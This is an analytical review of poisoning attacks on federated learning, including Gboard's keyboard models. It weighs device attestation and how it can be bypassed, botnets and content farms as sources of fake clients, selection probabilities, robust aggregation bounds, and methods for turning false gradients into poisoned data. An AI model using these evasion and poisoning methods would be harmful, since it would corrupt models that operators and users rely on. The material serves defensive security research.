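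On Android, Google does more of the checking through Play Integrity, the successor to SafetyNet. The app sends Google a request that includes a value from the operator, and Google returns a verdict. According to Google's *Integrity verdicts*, the operator's server should first confirm that the verdict belongs to the original request. It can then use the verdict to check whether the app matches a version from Google Play and which labels Google gave the device.

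| Device label | What it indicates on Android 13 or later |
|---|---|
| Strong (optional) | A certified device, as below, with a security update in the last year |
| Device | A certified device with a locked bootloader, running certified software from its manufacturer |
| Basic (optional) | A physical device with a key from Google, which may be rooted or uncertified |
| None | An emulator that fails Google's checks, or a rooted phone if the operator hasn't asked for the basic label |

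The bootloader is the program that starts the operating system, and a locked bootloader will not load an altered version of that system. Developers can also inspect the phone's signed record themselves instead of relying on Google's verdict. Google's *Implement hardware-backed attestation for digital credentials* advises those who do to check the challenge and confirm that Google has not revoked the key.

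### Software-based and hardware-backed verdicts

A software-based verdict relies on what the operating system reports about itself, and an attacker who controls the operating system can falsify that report. A hardware-backed verdict relies on a record of how the phone started, signed by a key in protected hardware. The difference matters most for model poisoning, because a model-poisoning attacker has to alter software on the phone.

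Since May 2025, all three Android labels have required hardware-backed evidence on Android 13 or later, according to Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices*. On older versions, the standard device label relies only partly on this evidence. On those phones, an operator can ask for the strong label, which requires hardware-backed evidence but not a recent security update.

Google estimated that the change would remove the device label from about 0.4% of responses, on average across apps. Some of these probably came from modified phones that had passed the older checks. Google gives no breakdown, and many people modify their phones only to customise them, so 0.4% is not an estimate of the malicious share. But it is four times the 0.1% ceiling that Shejwalkar and colleagues set for data poisoning, so even small weaknesses in attestation can matter.

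The requirements for the strong label became much stricter. Google expected about 14.5% of responses to lose it, because many phones had gone more than a year without a security update. A federated learning operator could exclude these phones from training, since they would still work normally and their owners would notice nothing, whereas a bank could hardly turn away that many customers. The model would then learn less from people with older phones.

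### What attestation does not detect

Google wanted phones to take part in training anonymously, so it could not check who their users were. Bonawitz and colleagues explain that the company instead used Android's attestation to help ensure that only genuine devices and apps participate. They claim only "some protection" against poisoning through compromised devices. They also note a potential concern that content farms, which produce fake activity for money, could use uncompromised phones to steer a model, but they leave this outside the scope of their paper.

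A content farm would pass every check in the table above, because it uses genuine phones, operating systems and apps and fakes only the typing. Even perfect attestation would therefore not prevent data poisoning, but it would force attackers to use real phones and the genuine training code.

Real attestation is also less reliable than that. The hardware record describes how a phone started, so it may not reveal an attacker who breaks in later through an unpatched flaw. Apple acknowledges that a compromised device could still pass and then obtain valid statements for modified apps on other devices. One compromised phone might therefore support many fake clients, so an attacker's share of the clients could exceed their share of the phones.

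Apple and Google both help developers detect when one phone is used to attest many clients. Apple provides an approximate count of the keys that a device has attested for an app in the past 30 days. Reinstalling the app also raises the count, so Apple recommends investigating sudden increases and not blocking people based on the count alone. Google tells developers when a device has requested unusually many verdicts in the past hour. These signals should expose a phone used to attest hundreds of clients more easily than one used to attest a few.

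Counting each device's contributions is difficult in a system designed to keep devices anonymous. *Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis* (2023) proposes checking the phone's identifying token inside protected server hardware, which then removes the token and signs the contribution. The servers that combine the data can verify that each contribution came from a real device but cannot identify the device. The paper also describes a version in which one party checks the device and limits how often it contributes, while another issues anonymous tokens. A system like this could enforce Gboard's waiting period between rounds, which currently depends on a timer on the phone.

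### How often attestation fails and who enforces it

People have bypassed Android's attestation. XDA Developers' *Google’s Remote Key Provisioning will be mandated in Android 13* describes hardware-backed keys as the "nail in the coffin" for bypasses of SafetyNet. But hardware-backed attestation also fails if a key leaks. Barnes and Willden (2019), in *Trust but verify attestation with revocation*, explain that manufacturers have had to install a key from Google on every device that comes with Android 8.0 or later. They list accidental disclosure, mishandling and suspected extraction by an attacker among the reasons for revoking a key.

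Revoking a key can also lock honest owners out of services that rely on it. Android 13 made a newer way of supplying keys mandatory, partly to solve this problem. Google also now changes a device's verdict automatically when it finds evidence of a compromised key. Neither measure shows how common leaks are. There appears to be no published rate of successful bypasses for either company's system, so the proportion of approved clients that are fake is unknown.

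Attestation also protects training only if the operator acts on the result. Play Integrity does not block anyone itself, and Google notes that some developers collect its verdicts only to analyse abuse. Small operators can adopt the service easily, since any Android developer can request up to 10,000 verdicts a day and those on Google Play can ask for more. The basic limit would let an operator that trains with 1,000 phones per round check ten rounds a day.

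No survey seems to have measured how many apps or federated learning systems reject devices that fail attestation. Google and Apple have both described using attestation in federated learning, so it is reasonable to assume they keep most fake clients out. That assumption is untested for smaller operators.

### Harmful apps on certified phones

Google regularly measures how many Android devices have a "potentially harmful application", its term for malware and other risky software. Its *Android Security Paper* (2026) gives a rate of about 0.009% for devices that use managed Google Play, a version of the app store in which employers control what staff can install. *Are managed Android devices really prone to malware?* (Bigdogburr, 2025), a post by a Google employee, gives the same figure for 2024 but applies it to devices in general. The chart in Google's *Android ecosystem security* has separate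 lines for all devices and enterprise devices, so 0.009% probably describes only enterprise devices.

Ordinary phones are likely to have a higher rate, because their owners can install what they like. Android Central's *Latest state of Android security* reported Google's finding that 0.08% of phones installing apps from Google Play had a harmful app in 2018. In 2014, about 1% of all Android phones had one. Security Affairs reported that the 2018 rate varied by Android version, from 0.06% to 0.66%.

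Among the ten countries with the most Android devices, Indonesia, India, Brazil and the United States had the highest infection rates in the report that Security Affairs covered. Google trains separate Gboard models for India and Brazil, so malware could affect a larger share of the clients for those models than the worldwide average suggests.

The figures of 0.009% and 0.08% are probably only by coincidence close to the expert ceilings of 0.01% for model poisoning and 0.1% for data poisoning, because a phone with a harmful app is not necessarily a malicious client. Android keeps each app in a sandbox, so a harmful app normally cannot read or change the keyboard's training data. Bigdogburr adds that many of the apps Google counts are just badly written and pose no threat. The remaining apps belong to many different criminals, while the ceilings describe what one attacker could control.

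The published rate also misses some infected phones. It covers only apps from Google Play on devices with Google's malware scanner, Play Protect, switched on, so it excludes apps from other sources and malware that the manufacturer or a supplier installed. In 2025, Google identified more than 27 million new malicious apps from outside Google Play. This figure counts apps rather than infected phones, and Google warned users about the apps or blocked them, but it suggests that the rate omits an important source of malware.

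For a single attacker who wants to poison one model, the rate probably overstates the danger on balance. But a certified phone with a harmful app can still run Gboard, and it will usually keep its device label because the app has not altered the operating system. Malware with permission to control other apps might be able to enter false text, which would be data poisoning on a genuine phone. Google offers signals that reveal such permissions and known malware, but the operator has to request them.

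### Botnets of TV boxes and cheap phones

Recent Android botnets are far larger than the number of phones an attacker would need to reach the ceilings. Google's *We're taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025) puts BadBox 2.0 at more than 10 million devices and calls it the largest known botnet of internet-connected TVs. CyberSec24's *BADBOX Malware Returns on Cheap Android Streaming Devices* (2026) describes a successor, BADBOX 3.0. *Google Dismantles XCPE Botnet of 1.3 Million Android Devices* (Arghire, 2026) reports on another network, and *Google takes down a massive Android TV botnet* (Bonggolto, 2026) identifies its devices as Android TV boxes. *Pre-Baked Firmware Malware Hits Budget Android Devices in 150+ Countries* (Townsend, 2026) covers malware that the security company Bitdefender found and named Midnight Mimosa.

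| Network | Reported scale | Devices | Could they pass as certified phones and run a keyboard app? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BADBOX 2.0 (2025) | Over 10 million devices | Uncertified devices, many of them TVs | No, unless attestation fails |
| BADBOX 3.0 (2026) | 40 billion false advertising requests a day at its peak | Cheap TV boxes, tablets and phones with open-source Android | Probably not, though the phones could run the app |
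| XCPE (2026) | 1.3 million devices | TV boxes | Certification unclear, but few people type much on a TV box |
| Midnight Mimosa (2026) | More than 150 countries | Mainly budget smartphones | They could run the app, and could pass if Google had certified them |

Play Protect covers more than 3 billion devices. The 10 million in BADBOX 2.0 are equivalent to about 0.3% of that number, and the 1.3 million in XCPE to about 0.04%. These percentages do not measure the malicious share of any phone app's devices. BADBOX 2.0 infected devices that lack Google's protections, so they are not among the 3 billion, and a server that requires the device label should reject them.

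Operators that don't use attestation are at greater risk. TV boxes are usually plugged in, connected to wi-fi and idle for much of the day, the conditions federated learning systems select for. If a streaming service trained its recommendations on such boxes and accepted any device, a large botnet might supply many of its clients. CyberSec24 reports that BADBOX 3.0 also lets outsiders route internet traffic through the homes of infected users. Fake clients could then appear to connect from ordinary households, so checking network addresses would be a poor substitute for attestation.

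A hardware-backed verdict also can't establish that a phone's manufacturer is honest. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) states that the device maker Videostrong Technology deliberately developed and ran the botnet for money. The verdict can establish that a phone is running its manufacturer's certified software, but if a manufacturer or supplier slipped malware into that software before Google certified it, the phone would pass.

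Google's certification tests make this harder, and XCPE does not show that it has happened on phones. Midnight Mimosa is more relevant because its malware came preinstalled on smartphones. If Google had certified the affected models, whoever controlled the malware might have had both genuine users and valid attestation. That would be a more realistic route to model poisoning than infected TV boxes, however many there were.

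### The price of a client that passes

Without attestation, fake clients cost almost nothing. Mozaffari and colleagues point out that free emulators let an attacker imitate many phones on a single computer and fully control their software. Requiring Google's device label should exclude those emulators. The attacker then needs either real phones, which Shejwalkar and colleagues price at about $25 each, or a compromised phone that can provide attestations for fake clients.

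Google's federated learning system checks the device and keeps the user anonymous, so an attacker doesn't need a separate identity for each phone. This makes the price of a fake online account less important. The price would matter more if the server also required Google's licence verdict, which confirms that a signed-in user obtained the app from Google Play. Even then, the attacker would have to pay for phones as well as accounts.

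The evidence fits the 0.01% ceiling on model poisoning reasonably well for a very large app with strict attestation. To reach that ceiling, one attacker would have to control one phone in 10,000 and run altered training software on each, with all of them still passing attestation. In 2018, harmful apps of every kind affected only about 0.08% of phones that installed from Google Play, and most of those apps would not have given anyone this much control. But this comparison cannot confirm the ceiling, because nobody has published how many altered phones pass attestation.

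Malware rates are even less useful for judging the 0.1% ceiling for data poisoning, because the attacker can use phones that have no malware. For Gboard's model for Portugal, reaching 0.1% would take roughly 830 phones and cost about $21,000, which a content farm could plausibly afford. Someone would have to produce the text, but the farm would not have to defeat attestation.

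## The probability that malicious clients are selected

An attacker with 830 phones that pass attestation can't poison a model until the server selects one of them. How often that happens depends on the share of clients that are malicious (M), the number of clients selected per round (n) and the number of rounds (T).

### The chance that a malicious client joins a round

Suppose the server picks clients uniformly at random from a large population. Each place in the round goes to an honest client with probability 1 − M, so the chance that at least one place goes to a malicious client is

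chance per round = 1 − (1 − M)^n

During training, the server makes n × T client selections. The attacker can therefore expect its clients to be selected M × n × T times, and the probability that at least one is selected is 1 − (1 − M)^(n × T).

Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated handwritten character recognition with 50 clients per round and 500 rounds. If 0.01% of clients are malicious, the upper limit experts give for model poisoning, each round has a 0.5% chance of including a malicious client. Over the whole training run, the attacker can expect 2.5 participations and has a 92% chance of at least one. With 5,000 clients per round, the chance per round rises to 39% and the expected number of participations to 250.

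| Malicious share | Clients per round | Chance per round of at least one malicious client | Expected participations in 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 50 | 0.5% | 2.5 |
| 0.01% | 5,000 | 39% | 250 |
| 0.1% | 50 | 4.9% | 25 |
| 0.1% | 5,000 | 99.3% | 2,500 |
| 1% | 50 | 39% | 250 |
| 20% | 50 | Over 99.99% | 5,000 |

This probability varies just as widely among deployed systems. If 0.01% of clients are malicious, a batch of 100 updates at Meta has a 1% chance of including one from a malicious client, while a Gboard round of 6,500 phones has a 48% chance of including a malicious phone. For Gboard's Portugal model, 0.01% is 83 phones, which would be expected to participate about 345 times in total over 530 rounds, or roughly four times each.

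The formula is slightly inaccurate because a server doesn't pick the same client twice in one round. The error is negligible when a few thousand phones are selected from millions, but it matters in a small simulation. *Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks* (2023) gives the example of 100 clients, five of them malicious, with 20 selected per round. The exact chance of selecting at least one malicious client is 68%, compared with 64% from the formula.

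### Plain averaging: one selection can be enough

Since one boosted update can move a plain average anywhere, what matters is whether the attacker gets in at all, and how early.

Shejwalkar and colleagues found that model poisoning did less damage to plain averaging than earlier work had suggested. They attribute this to the way the server samples clients, because many rounds include no malicious clients when fewer than 1% of all clients are malicious. This is true of their simulations, which selected 25 to 50 clients per round. If 0.01% of clients are malicious and the server selects 50 per round, 99.5% of rounds include no malicious clients. But they also say that production systems may select up to 5,000 clients per round, which would lower that share to 61%. The protection comes largely from selecting few clients per round, and a system the size of Gboard would have much less of it if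 it used plain averaging.

Their measure of damage also makes training with few clients per round look more robust. They define attack impact using the highest accuracy the model reaches in any round. If an attacker is first selected in round 300 and ruins the model, the measure still counts the accuracy reached by round 299. When 0.01% of clients are malicious and each round selects 50 clients, it takes 200 rounds on average to select the first malicious one, and more than 138 rounds half the time. With 5,000 clients per round, it takes 2.5 rounds on average.

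The measurement makes some sense, since a provider that notices a collapse can restore a saved copy of the model. But a provider with large rounds would have no good copy to restore, and would have to find a way to keep the attacker out before it could train anything.

### Bounded updates: the number of clients per round cancels out

Clipping changes the calculation, because with equal weights one client can then move the average by at most the limit divided by n. Multiplying by the expected number of participations gives the attacker's expected total push over the whole of training:

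(M × n × T) × (limit / n) = M × T × limit

The attacker's expected total influence does not depend on the number of clients per round. If 0.01% of clients are malicious and training lasts 500 rounds, malicious clients can expect to be selected 2.5 times with 50 clients per round, or 250 times with 5,000. Each selection can move the model by up to 1/50 of the limit on a single update in the first case and 1/5,000 in the second, so the expected total is 5% of that limit in both. Smaller rounds only make the result more variable, because malicious clients may never be selected or may be selected several times with a large effect each time.

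The total that malicious clients can contribute is tiny compared with what honest clients can, but it doesn't directly measure harm. The attacker can push the model in the same direction every time, whereas honest updates partly cancel out and shrink as training converges. A small total may still matter for a backdoor on inputs that honest clients rarely have.

The simulations by Shejwalkar and colleagues fit this reasoning. With 1% of clients malicious, they varied the number of clients selected per round and saw no noticeable change in the impact of attacks under norm bounding, Multi-Krum or trimmed mean, or of data poisoning under plain averaging. Only model poisoning under plain averaging did more damage when more clients were selected. Fang and colleagues had already reported that the number selected made no noticeable difference to the impact of their own attacks. Experiments with few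 clients per round are therefore a fair guide to rounds with many, at least for untargeted attacks and as long as the server bounds updates.

### Rounds with a malicious majority

Robust aggregators only work while most of the updates in a round are honest. Random selection can break that condition even when most of the population is honest. Let A be the number of malicious clients in a population of N, and let C(a, b) be the number of ways to choose b items from a. The chance that a round of n clients contains exactly m malicious ones follows the hypergeometric distribution:

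chance of exactly m = C(A, m) × C(N − A, n − m) / C(N, n)

The chance of a malicious majority in a round of n clients is the sum of the probabilities of selecting exactly m malicious clients, for every m above n/2. Suppose 20% of a large population is malicious. With ten clients per round, the chance of a malicious majority is 0.64% in any one round and 96% in at least one of 500 rounds. With 50 clients per round, those chances fall to about one in two million and one in 4,000.

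At the shares of malicious phones that experts consider realistic, a malicious majority is not a danger. The attacker's 83 phones in Portugal could never be a majority of 6,500. Malicious majorities are a problem when rounds are small and the malicious share is high, as in many simulations and perhaps in some consortia that don't use every member in every round.

The same formula can be used to check two examples in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*. One has 100 clients, with ten selected per round. For a 99% chance of at least four malicious clients in a round, the paper calculates that the attacker must control at least 71 of the 100. That is correct if the server can pick the same client more than once in a round; otherwise, the minimum is 69. The difference is trivial, and the example illustrates well how many clients an attacker must control to have a fixed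 number of them selected each round.

The other example is more misleading because it treats the chance that one particular client is selected five times in a row as the chance of an attack lasting five rounds. If the server selects 10% of clients per round, the paper gives this chance as 0.1^5, or 0.001%, and calls it "almost impossible". An attacker with several clients needs only one of them to be selected in each round. With ten malicious clients among 100, and ten clients selected per round, the chance that a round includes at least one malicious client is 67%, and the chance that five given rounds all do is about 13%.

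An attack over consecutive rounds is still very unlikely in a phone system with small rounds. If 0.01% of clients are malicious and each round selects 50 clients, the chance that at least one malicious client is selected in each of five given rounds is about three in a trillion. With Gboard's 6,500 phones per round, the chance is 2.5%. If selections were independent, such a run would almost certainly occur somewhere in 530 rounds of that size. Whether continuous attacks are realistic therefore depends heavily on round size.

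### How large a round must be for robust aggregation to work

Most proofs about robust aggregators assume that every client takes part in every round. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024) analyse the case where the server selects only some clients, and each takes several training steps before sending an update. They replace the average in the ordinary training procedure with a robust aggregator, which the operator sets to tolerate up to b malicious updates per round.

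Their simplest case is a round with one client. If that client is malicious, it controls the model, so training stays clean with probability (1 − M)^T. Over 500 rounds, that is 95% at a malicious share of 0.01% and practically zero at 20%. With larger rounds, the guarantee requires the number of malicious clients to stay within b in every round. Allouah and colleagues prove that this happens with probability at least p if

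n ≥ ln(T / (1 − p)) / D(b/n, M)

where D(x, y) = x ln(x/y) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − y)). D measures how far the tolerated share, b/n, lies above the malicious share of the population. The proof uses a standard bound on the hypergeometric distribution, by which the chance of reaching b malicious clients in one round is at most e^(−n × D). The condition makes that chance no more than (1 − p)/T per round, so over T rounds the total chance of failure is at most 1 − p.

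Their main theorem then shows that training settles close to a point where further steps no longer reduce the honest clients' average error. It needs several assumptions:

- The slope of each honest client's error changes smoothly as the parameters change.
- The random noise in each client's training steps has a limited variance, σ².
- Honest clients' data differ from one another by a limited amount, ζ².
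- The server selects clients uniformly at random, and the operator knows an upper limit on the malicious share, which must be below half.
- Training steps are small enough, and the aggregator's error is at most a fixed multiple of the spread among the honest updates.

Part of the remaining error shrinks towards zero as training continues. The part caused by malicious clients does not. For trimmed mean it is proportional to

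(b/n) × (σ²/K + ζ²)

where K is the number of training steps each client takes per round. More local steps average out the noise and leave malicious clients less to hide behind, provided each step is small enough. They do nothing about the differences between honest clients' data.

The paper derives two thresholds from this. Above the lower one, the guarantee holds for some b that is less than half the number of clients in the round, and the operator can choose that b. Above the higher one, the damage from malicious clients is proportional to their share of the population, which is the best any such method can achieve. The table applies both formulas to 500 rounds and a 99% chance of success.

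| Malicious share | Clients per round for any guarantee | Clients per round for damage in proportion to the malicious share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 6 | 366,000 |
| 0.1% | 7 | 36,600 |
| 1% | 10 | 3,660 |
| 10% | 26 | 369 |
| 20% | 57 | 186 |

A low malicious share isn't more dangerous than a high one, although the right-hand column looks alarming for phones. A small round can't be set to tolerate as little as 0.01%, because one client is a much larger fraction of it. If 0.01% of clients are malicious, the condition above requires an operator to tolerate three malicious updates in a round of 50 clients (6%) and eight in a round of 6,500 (0.12%). The guaranteed limit on the damage is therefore about 50 times lower in the larger round.

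This is consistent with the finding that round size made no difference to robust aggregators in simulations. The theorem bounds the worst possible damage, and the simulated attacks may have done far less.

Allouah and colleagues also looked for the threshold in simulation. With 150 clients, 30 of them malicious, training failed when the server selected fewer than 30 clients per round. However, they built much of this result into the simulation, which set every model parameter to zero whenever the number of malicious clients in a round exceeded the tolerance, on the assumption that the attackers had taken control. The experiment confirms how often such rounds occur, but it doesn't show how much damage a real attack would do in one.

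A more important gap for deployed systems is that the theory doesn't cover norm bounding with a fixed limit, the defence that Google's privacy method provides. If all honest updates are identical, the paper's definition of robustness requires the aggregator to return exactly that update, but an average that includes one clipped malicious update will be slightly different. Norm bounding may still work well, but the evidence for it has to come from experiments and from the limit it places on each client's influence.

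### Surviving a bad round

Later work tries to protect training even when malicious clients outnumber honest ones in some rounds. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada, 2025) argues that the approach of Allouah and colleagues requires too many clients per round, offers no protection once a majority is malicious, and is vulnerable to attackers who send small, plausible errors that accumulate over many rounds.

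Their own method stores a running average of each client's past updates on the server. In every round, the robust aggregator combines new values from the selected clients with stored values for the rest. The proportion of malicious clients among its inputs therefore always equals that in the whole population, regardless of which clients are selected.

The experiment used 25 clients, five of them malicious. In the harder setting, each client had a 10% chance of joining a round, so rounds averaged 2.5 clients and malicious clients outnumbered honest ones about 7% of the time. Standard training with a robust aggregator collapsed within the first pass through the data, while the new method kept learning. However, the new method did poorly with some aggregators when they could not handle the combination of malicious share and participation rate.

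The method suits a group of organisations that take part regularly. It suits phones poorly, because the server would have to keep a separate record for each one and most phones contribute too rarely for the record to stay current. Keeping separate records would also defeat the purpose of systems designed to store only combined updates.

Another approach is to clip the change in each client's gradient (the direction and size of its proposed correction) from one model to the next. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026), a thesis, presents this as a way to survive rounds in which most participating clients are malicious. A single such round could otherwise destroy the training. Allouah and colleagues note that the analysis of this method relies on occasional rounds in which all clients take part. An operator could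 arrange that with 20 hospitals but not with a million phones.

For phones, these methods solve a problem that rarely arises when the share of malicious clients is realistic. They matter more for smaller systems with irregular participation. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (Maric and Abbas, 2026) considers networks that include satellites, where few clients may be reachable at once. In its example, 15% of 200 clients are malicious and each client has a 2% chance of taking part, so a typical round has four clients. The malicious share reaches a third in about 21% of rounds. As a simple remedy, the paper suggests holding updates back until at least eight have arrived.

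### How attackers can get selected more often

All the calculations so far assume that malicious clients are no more likely to take part than honest ones. Maric and Abbas give a formula for when they are. If malicious clients take part v times as often, their share of the places in training is

effective share = M × v / (M × v + 1 − M)

When the malicious share is small, this is roughly M × v. In Gboard's model for English in India, phones that were always available could have taken part about 5.5 times as often as the average phone. If the malicious phones were always available, a malicious share of 0.01% would have the same effect as a share of 0.055%, and the chance of at least one malicious phone in a round of 6,500 would rise from 48% to 97%.

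That would be a serious change under plain averaging. Under clipping, it makes the attacker's total influence 5.5 times larger, but from a very low starting point. If the attacker's phones are 0.01% of the total, they would have to take part 9,999 times as often as honest ones to make up half of an average round, whereas at 20% they would have to take part only four times as often. High availability is therefore much more dangerous in a system where the attacker already has many clients.

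Attackers can also exploit servers that choose clients on merit. *A Four-Pronged Defense Against Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2023) points out that if a server favours clients with a good record, an attacker can send honest updates until it is trusted, then be selected constantly while sending harmful ones. The paper proposes judging clients on both their whole record and their last ten participations. *A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Client Selection in Federated Learning* (2022) adds more generally that malicious clients can change their behaviour or data to look more attractive to whatever selection rule the server uses. Random selection avoids this problem, and phones often have too little history for the server to judge them by.

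An attacker can also raise their share of participating clients by keeping honest ones out. *Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning* (Severi, Jagielski and colleagues, 2022) examines attackers who block chosen clients' network traffic, even when it is encrypted. Blocking significantly lowered accuracy for a targeted group of users, and adding a few poisoning clients lowered it further. Blocking phones at random would achieve little, since cutting off half of the honest ones only doubles a tiny malicious share. The attack is more worrying when accuracy for a particular group depends on a few clients whose traffic the attacker can identify.

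The server could also rig the selection. *Lotto* (2024) describes a protocol that prevents this and keeps the share of compromised clients in each round close to their share of the population. The protocol was designed to protect clients' privacy from a dishonest server, and it does little against poisoning because such a server can alter the model without help from clients.

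## What an attacker can do with poisoned data alone

Once the server selects a malicious client, the harm depends on what the attacker controls on that device. Data poisoning is possible on more phones than model poisoning because the attacker does not have to compromise the phone's software. But the attacker cannot set the update directly, since the genuine training code computes it from the data, and researchers disagree about how much protection that gives.

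### What the training code rules out

Training uses gradients, which list, for each parameter, how much the model's error would change if that parameter rose slightly. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that data cannot produce every possible gradient, and illustrate this with max(x, y), which returns the larger of two numbers. If x is 7 and y is 3, raising x slightly raises the result by the same amount, so the slope is 1. Raising y slightly changes nothing, so the slope is 0. Other values also give slopes of 0 or 1, so no data would produce a slope of a million, although an attacker who writes the update directly can report one.

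Many neural networks contain functions like this one, but the training code multiplies their slopes by other quantities, such as the inputs and the size of the prediction error. The gradient of a whole network can therefore take many values besides 0 and 1. The example shows that poisoned data gives an attacker less freedom than false updates do, but it does not show how large the difference is.

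### A proof that data can be enough

In some systems, an attacker can reach the same final model with poisoned data as with false gradients. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) proves this for personalised federated learning, where each client has its own model and the server maintains a shared one. Training minimises the error of each client's model on that client's data, plus a penalty that grows with the distance between the client's model and the shared one. As the penalty gets stronger, the system approaches ordinary federated learning, in which all clients have the same model.

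The theorem applies to any target model the attacker might choose. If they can steer the shared model to that target by sending false gradients, then some dataset would make genuine training end as close to the target as they like. The converse is also true. The proof relies on several assumptions:

- Each client's error is a convex function of the parameters, which means it is shaped like a bowl and has no separate valleys where training could get stuck.
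- A client with enough data can bring its own model as close as it likes to any model it prefers, whatever the other clients do. The researchers call this local PAC* learning.
- The server uses a constant step size, and the attacker's false gradients settle down to a fixed value.
- The penalty takes one of a few standard forms.

The attacker can then convert false gradients into data in two steps.

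1. They work out which client model, if it never changed, would pull on the shared model in the same way as the false gradients eventually do.
2. They invent many inputs and label them with that model's answers. Genuine training on enough of these examples reproduces the model almost exactly.

Suppose there are ten clients and a single parameter. Nine honest clients have enough data to hold their models at +1, and the attacker wants the shared model at −5. If the penalty is the squared distance, the best shared value is the mean of the ten models, so the attacker's model has to be at −59. The attacker can get it there by supplying many examples for which −59 is the right answer.

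This is compatible with the max(x, y) example, which concerns a single gradient. The theorem concerns the final model, and poisoned data can lead training to the same final model even though it cannot produce every gradient along the way.

If the penalty is the plain distance instead of its square, the best shared value in the example is the median, which stays at +1. The plain distance limits how hard any one client can pull on the shared model, much as norm bounding limits the length of an update. When Farhadkhani and colleagues tested false gradients against ten honest users, the attack took over a system with the squared penalty but failed against one with the plain distance.

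They then converted the successful attack into data. The task was to recognise handwritten digits, and the goal of the attack was a model that labelled every 0 as 1, every 1 as 2, and so on. One attacker with 2,000 invented images outweighed ten honest users with 6,000 images each. The attacker used little data, but was one of only 11 participants and had to observe the shared model to design the images. These images also contained impossible pixel values. Valid images worked equally well, but the attacker needed considerably more of them.

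The theorem sets no limit on the amount of data, which is a serious gap for phones. Farhadkhani and colleagues show that a single poisoned example is enough for linear regression, but its values grow so large as users are added that a simple outlier check could catch it. If the attacker wants ordinary-looking values, the number of examples needed grows with the square of the number of users, so going from ten users to a million multiplies it by ten billion.

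The theorem also does not cover most neural networks. Swapping two neurons can leave a network's behaviour unchanged, so many sets of parameters are equally good and a client has no single preferred model to recover. The theorem does apply if training adjusts only the last layer of a network.

Farhadkhani and colleagues present their result as a reply to Shejwalkar and colleagues, and conclude that false gradients are not an unrealistic threat. Their argument is convincing for simple models with few users and no limit on data. It does not show that someone typing into phones could damage a keyboard model as much as someone who has hacked the phones.

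### Whether defences against false updates are excessive

If attackers can only poison data, a defence built to withstand arbitrary updates might seem wasteful. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, found that it is not, for a broad class of models. They proved that even when f of n clients can only poison their data, no method of the usual kind can guarantee a training error below a constant multiple of

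(f/n) × (ζ²/μ)

where ζ² again measures how much honest clients' data differ and μ how steeply the error rises away from its minimum. Trimmed mean, combined with a running average of each client's gradients, achieves an error of this order even against arbitrary updates. A designer therefore loses little in the worst case by preparing for the stronger attacker.

Data poisoning and arbitrary updates do differ in how they affect accuracy on new data. In *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025) measured how much the error on an example can change when one honest training example changes. This sensitivity limits the gap between performance on training data and on new data. For convex errors and a particular robust aggregator, with f malicious clients out of n, data poisoning adds a term proportional to f/(n − f), which stays below 1 while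 malicious clients are a minority. Arbitrary updates add at least a constant multiple of √(f/(n − 2f)), which grows without limit as the malicious share approaches half.

Boudou and colleagues attribute the difference to two restrictions on data poisoners, who must fix their data before training and can only produce gradients that the error function allows. However, their lower bound for arbitrary updates holds only when at least a third of clients are malicious, so they have not proved that the difference exists for the small shares that matter on phones.

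### Turning false gradients into images

Neural networks were the main case that the equivalence theorem left open. In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi (2025) tested whether an attacker could find images whose gradients on a network imitate false ones. Their method repeats the following steps throughout training.

1. The attacker takes the current model and computes honest gradients on a separate set of similar images, because they cannot see the honest participants' data.
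2. From these they work out a malicious gradient that they would like to send.
3. They start with arbitrary images and repeatedly adjust the pixels until the gradient that the images produce is as close as possible to the malicious one. After each adjustment, they force the pixels back into the valid range.
4. They add the finished images to the next batch of training data.

An exact match may not exist, because each image contains only 3,072 numbers, while the main network in the experiments had 1.6 million parameters. The experiments tested three kinds of malicious gradient. One reversed the direction of training, and another was designed to stall it. The most effective, called "Little is Enough", takes the average of the honest gradients and shifts it by a small multiple of their spread. This makes it look fairly ordinary and may also make it easier to reproduce with real images.

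The task was to sort CIFAR10's small colour photographs into ten classes, so guessing would give 10% accuracy. With stochastic gradient descent and plain averaging, poisoning only 1% of each batch using "Little is Enough" made three of four training runs break down, and every poisoned image was valid. With Multi-Krum set to tolerate 10%, poisoning 5% of each batch still caused severe damage. The researchers describe this as the first time that poisoned data has reduced a neural network to guessing.

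False gradients were still much more reliable than poisoned images. Under plain averaging, all three kinds of false gradient reduced accuracy to about 10% when they made up 1% of the inputs, while the other two kinds of poisoned image only slightly slowed training at that level. Poisoned images also failed to ruin the network when training used Adam, a common alternative to stochastic gradient descent that rescales each step and so prevents very large ones. With Adam, poisoning 1% of each batch lowered the best accuracy from about 67% to 66%. Poisoning 20% lowered it to between 61% and 63%, and training took at least four times as long to reach that accuracy.

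The attacker in these experiments sees the current model at every step and makes new poison each time. The practical data poisoner described by Shejwalkar and colleagues can do neither, and an attacker who had broken into a phone to see the model could send the false gradient directly. Bouaziz and colleagues call their assumptions, which they chose in order to compare data and gradients on equal terms, "an impractical threat model for now".

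An attacker could copy the model from one hacked phone and use it to design poison for many others, but this would probably work less well. The phones in a round train soon after they download the model, so the poison would usually be at least one round out of date. Each phone also takes several training steps, and data designed for the downloaded model would probably become less effective after the first step. For a keyboard, the poison would have to be text, which the attacker cannot adjust in tiny amounts as they can pixels.

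The 1% in this experiment is a share of the examples in every batch. To supply 1% of the phones in an average round, an attacker would need 1% of the population, which is about 8,300 phones for Gboard's Portugal model. That is ten times the ceiling for data poisoning. Bouaziz and colleagues think contamination could be far higher than a fraction of a percent, and cite estimates that 5 to 15% of Twitter users are bots. That is a reasonable concern for data gathered from open websites, but website bots do not have to pass a phone's attestation.

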